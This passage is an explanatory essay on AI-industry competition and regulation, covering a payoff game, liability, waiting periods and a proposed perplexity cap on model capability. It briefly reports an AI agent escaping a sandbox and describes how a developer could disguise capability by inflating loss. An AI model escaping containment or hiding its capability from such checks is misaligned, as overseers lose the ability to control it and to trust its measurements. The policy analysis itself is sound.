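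The disagreement matters most inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project points out that AI laboratories are lightly regulated, very good at using AI, and able to put a new model to work on research immediately. A bank will probably be fine with this year's second-best model, but a laboratory that uses it for research may fall further behind every month, because a rival is using the better model to build the next one. Competitive pressure against normal design is therefore strongest for systems that automate AI research, where normal design is also hardest to maintain.

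### A game for two developers

A small game shows why two developers might both take a risk that neither wants. Each chooses either a normal design, which it has good reason to think will behave as expected, or a radical one. The numbers are illustrative, and each developer prefers higher ones.

If both choose normal designs, each earns 5. If only one chooses a radical design, it takes most of the market and earns 8, leaving 2 for the other. If both choose radical designs, they split the market again and earn 5 each. But each radical choice also costs *both* developers an expected 2, because an accident would hurt the whole industry. Subtracting those losses gives the following results, with A's first:

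| | B chooses normal | B chooses radical |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses normal** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A chooses radical** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B chooses a normal design, A gets 6 from a radical design and 5 from a normal one. If B chooses a radical design, A gets 1 from a radical design and 0 from a normal one. A radical design is better for A in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore choose radical designs and get 1 each, instead of the 5 each would get if both chose normal ones.

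Now suppose a liability law makes each developer pay for more of the harm its radical design does to other people, which raises its expected loss from 2 to 4. The loss it causes its rival stays at 2.

| | B chooses normal | B chooses radical |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses normal** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A chooses radical** | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

A normal design is now better whatever the other developer does, and both get 5. The change happens when a developer's own loss exceeds the 3 it gains in the market by choosing a radical design.

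The result depends on the assumption that radical designs only move customers from one company to another. They may also create something new, as the jet engine did. If two radical designs enlarged the market so that each developer earned more than 9 before losses, both would do better in the first version of the game by taking the risk. The developers in the game also know the size of the danger, but in practice developers disagree about it.

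Repeating the game helps caution. Suppose each developer chooses a normal design until the other cheats, and then chooses radical designs forever. Cheating gains 1 in the first round and loses 4 in every later one. If $\delta$ is the chance that there will be another round, cheating doesn't pay when

$$1 \le \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{5}$$

That requires little, but it works only if each developer can see what the other has done, and much AI research is secret. It also fails if one round of cheating wins a permanent lead, which some people expect from self-improving AI.

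### Making caution less expensive

Liability has the advantage that nobody has to decide which designs are normal. A developer that understands its system well can expect fewer accidents and lower liability costs. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability works partly this way.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a design has one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion could lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. Victims must also prove what caused their losses, which is difficult when an agent combines one company's model with another's tools.

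Large buyers can change the payoffs sooner. Suppose that, in the first version of the game, careful customers reduce the lone radical developer's earnings from 8 to 6 and raise the other developer's from 2 to 4. After losses, a radical design against a normal one brings 4 instead of 5, and a normal design against a radical one brings 2 instead of 1. Normal design becomes the better choice without any new law. Governments and hospitals could do this by paying for dependable performance on a fixed version of a model, and by publishing their test results so that other buyers can see what they are paying for. They should ask for evidence rather than a particular architecture, or they may accidentally choose a design for the whole industry, as the Navy did for nuclear power.

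Common standards work by placing the same burden on every developer. The minimum controls due under the White House accord could help a little with this, though the commitments are voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had hoped companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". By September 2026 he no longer thought that was enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called for slower improvement in model capabilities.

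Two months later, Amodei proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successor. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

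A wait helps by giving engineers experience with a design before they build on it, but 14 days is not much experience. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew only that a model had run for 14 days without a failure would give it even odds of running another 14 without one. Anthropic will know more than that from its tests, but a company in a three-month race probably can't wait long enough to be sure the model is reliable, which is a reason to make the wait apply to everyone.

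Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the companies police themselves. The leading company has an interest in rules that slow everyone down. Those rules may still be good, so it makes sense for somebody else to write and enforce them.

Governments may not know enough to do that yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. This would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow developers. As examples of rules that went wrong, Winter and Bullock cite heavy regulation of nuclear power, which they think kept a clean source of energy too expensive, and a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A law that favored today's normal AI designs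 by name could become obsolete just as quickly. The paper's approach is less useful if dangerous systems arrive before governments have built up the expertise.

### A limit on how capable models may become

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed slowing the race more directly by having laboratories agree to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they accept that competition drives progress and helps prevent power from concentrating in a few hands, but they think cautious laboratories need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from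 a sandbox.

Each limit could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing it. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which comes from the same loss that scaling laws predict:

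$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid models from going below a certain value. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in computation would reduce perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.1. The main advantage of such a limit is that laboratories already measure the loss, which has remained a useful measure of progress while one benchmark after another became too easy for models.

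Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he sees three drawbacks to using the loss as a limit. The technology section of the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技) set out his reasons in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

The measure covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

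History makes this problem look serious. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress until late 2025.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat at almost no cost by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an absurd but clear example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives a probability of zero to words that really occur, and it could still be brilliant. A subtler cheat would also work. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each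 of those a probability of $e^{-100}$. Its average loss rises by about

$$0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$$

which hides most of the improvement from that hundredfold increase in computation. An auditor would catch this trick, but might have trouble with an unusual choice of training data that had a similar effect and also a plausible excuse.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Unused discoveries would then pile up, which Larsen and colleagues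 call an *overhang*, and a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could advance very quickly.

None of this makes the limit useless. Ivanov tried to estimate how much it would slow progress by fitting a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

$$\text{capability score} = a + b \ln(\text{perplexity}) + c\,t$$

Here $t$ is the release date, so $c$ is the yearly improvement among models with the same perplexity. The estimate of $c$ is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points that the best open models gained each year, so a limit on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the models in the sample came from companies that were free to improve pretraining. If that route had been closed, they would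 have put more money and people into the other one.

Half speed would still be a large change, and Larsen and colleagues support the limit despite its flaws. They expect a shared standard to be easier to amend than to create. Besides the loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Would a limit favor normal design?

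A limit on perplexity does not measure how well engineers understand a model, and it could easily favor the less familiar design. Suppose a company builds a slightly larger version of a model that companies have used for two years, trains it in the same way, and gets a perplexity just below the permitted minimum. The limit would forbid that model but allow one with a permitted perplexity that was trained with a new kind of reinforcement learning nobody has used outside one laboratory. This is Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning restated in Vincenti's terms, which neither Kaplan nor OpenAI uses.

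A limit on a model's final capability would close that loophole, but it would favor less capable models rather than normal ones. A developer could still meet it with a weak model of an entirely new kind. Less capable models are safer in some ways, since they can do less harm and researchers can explain more of what they do. A limit would also let companies keep the same model in use for longer and learn how it fails, but they would lose this benefit if they replaced the model every month with a differently trained one of equal ability.

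The requirements for exceeding the limit affect design more than where the limit is set. If a developer has to show that people can monitor the new model and predict its important failures, a well-understood design has a commercial advantage because it can be approved sooner. A requirement only to complete a set of tests would instead favor whichever designs pass them.

Amodei's waiting period could work the same way. The wait before release could be 60 days for a model that differs from its predecessor only in size, and 90 or more for one with a new training method. The European code already does roughly this by treating models more leniently when they are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Varying the wait would give developers a reason to change one thing at a time, though outside evaluators would have to set it for each model to avoid a repeat of the 737 MAX.
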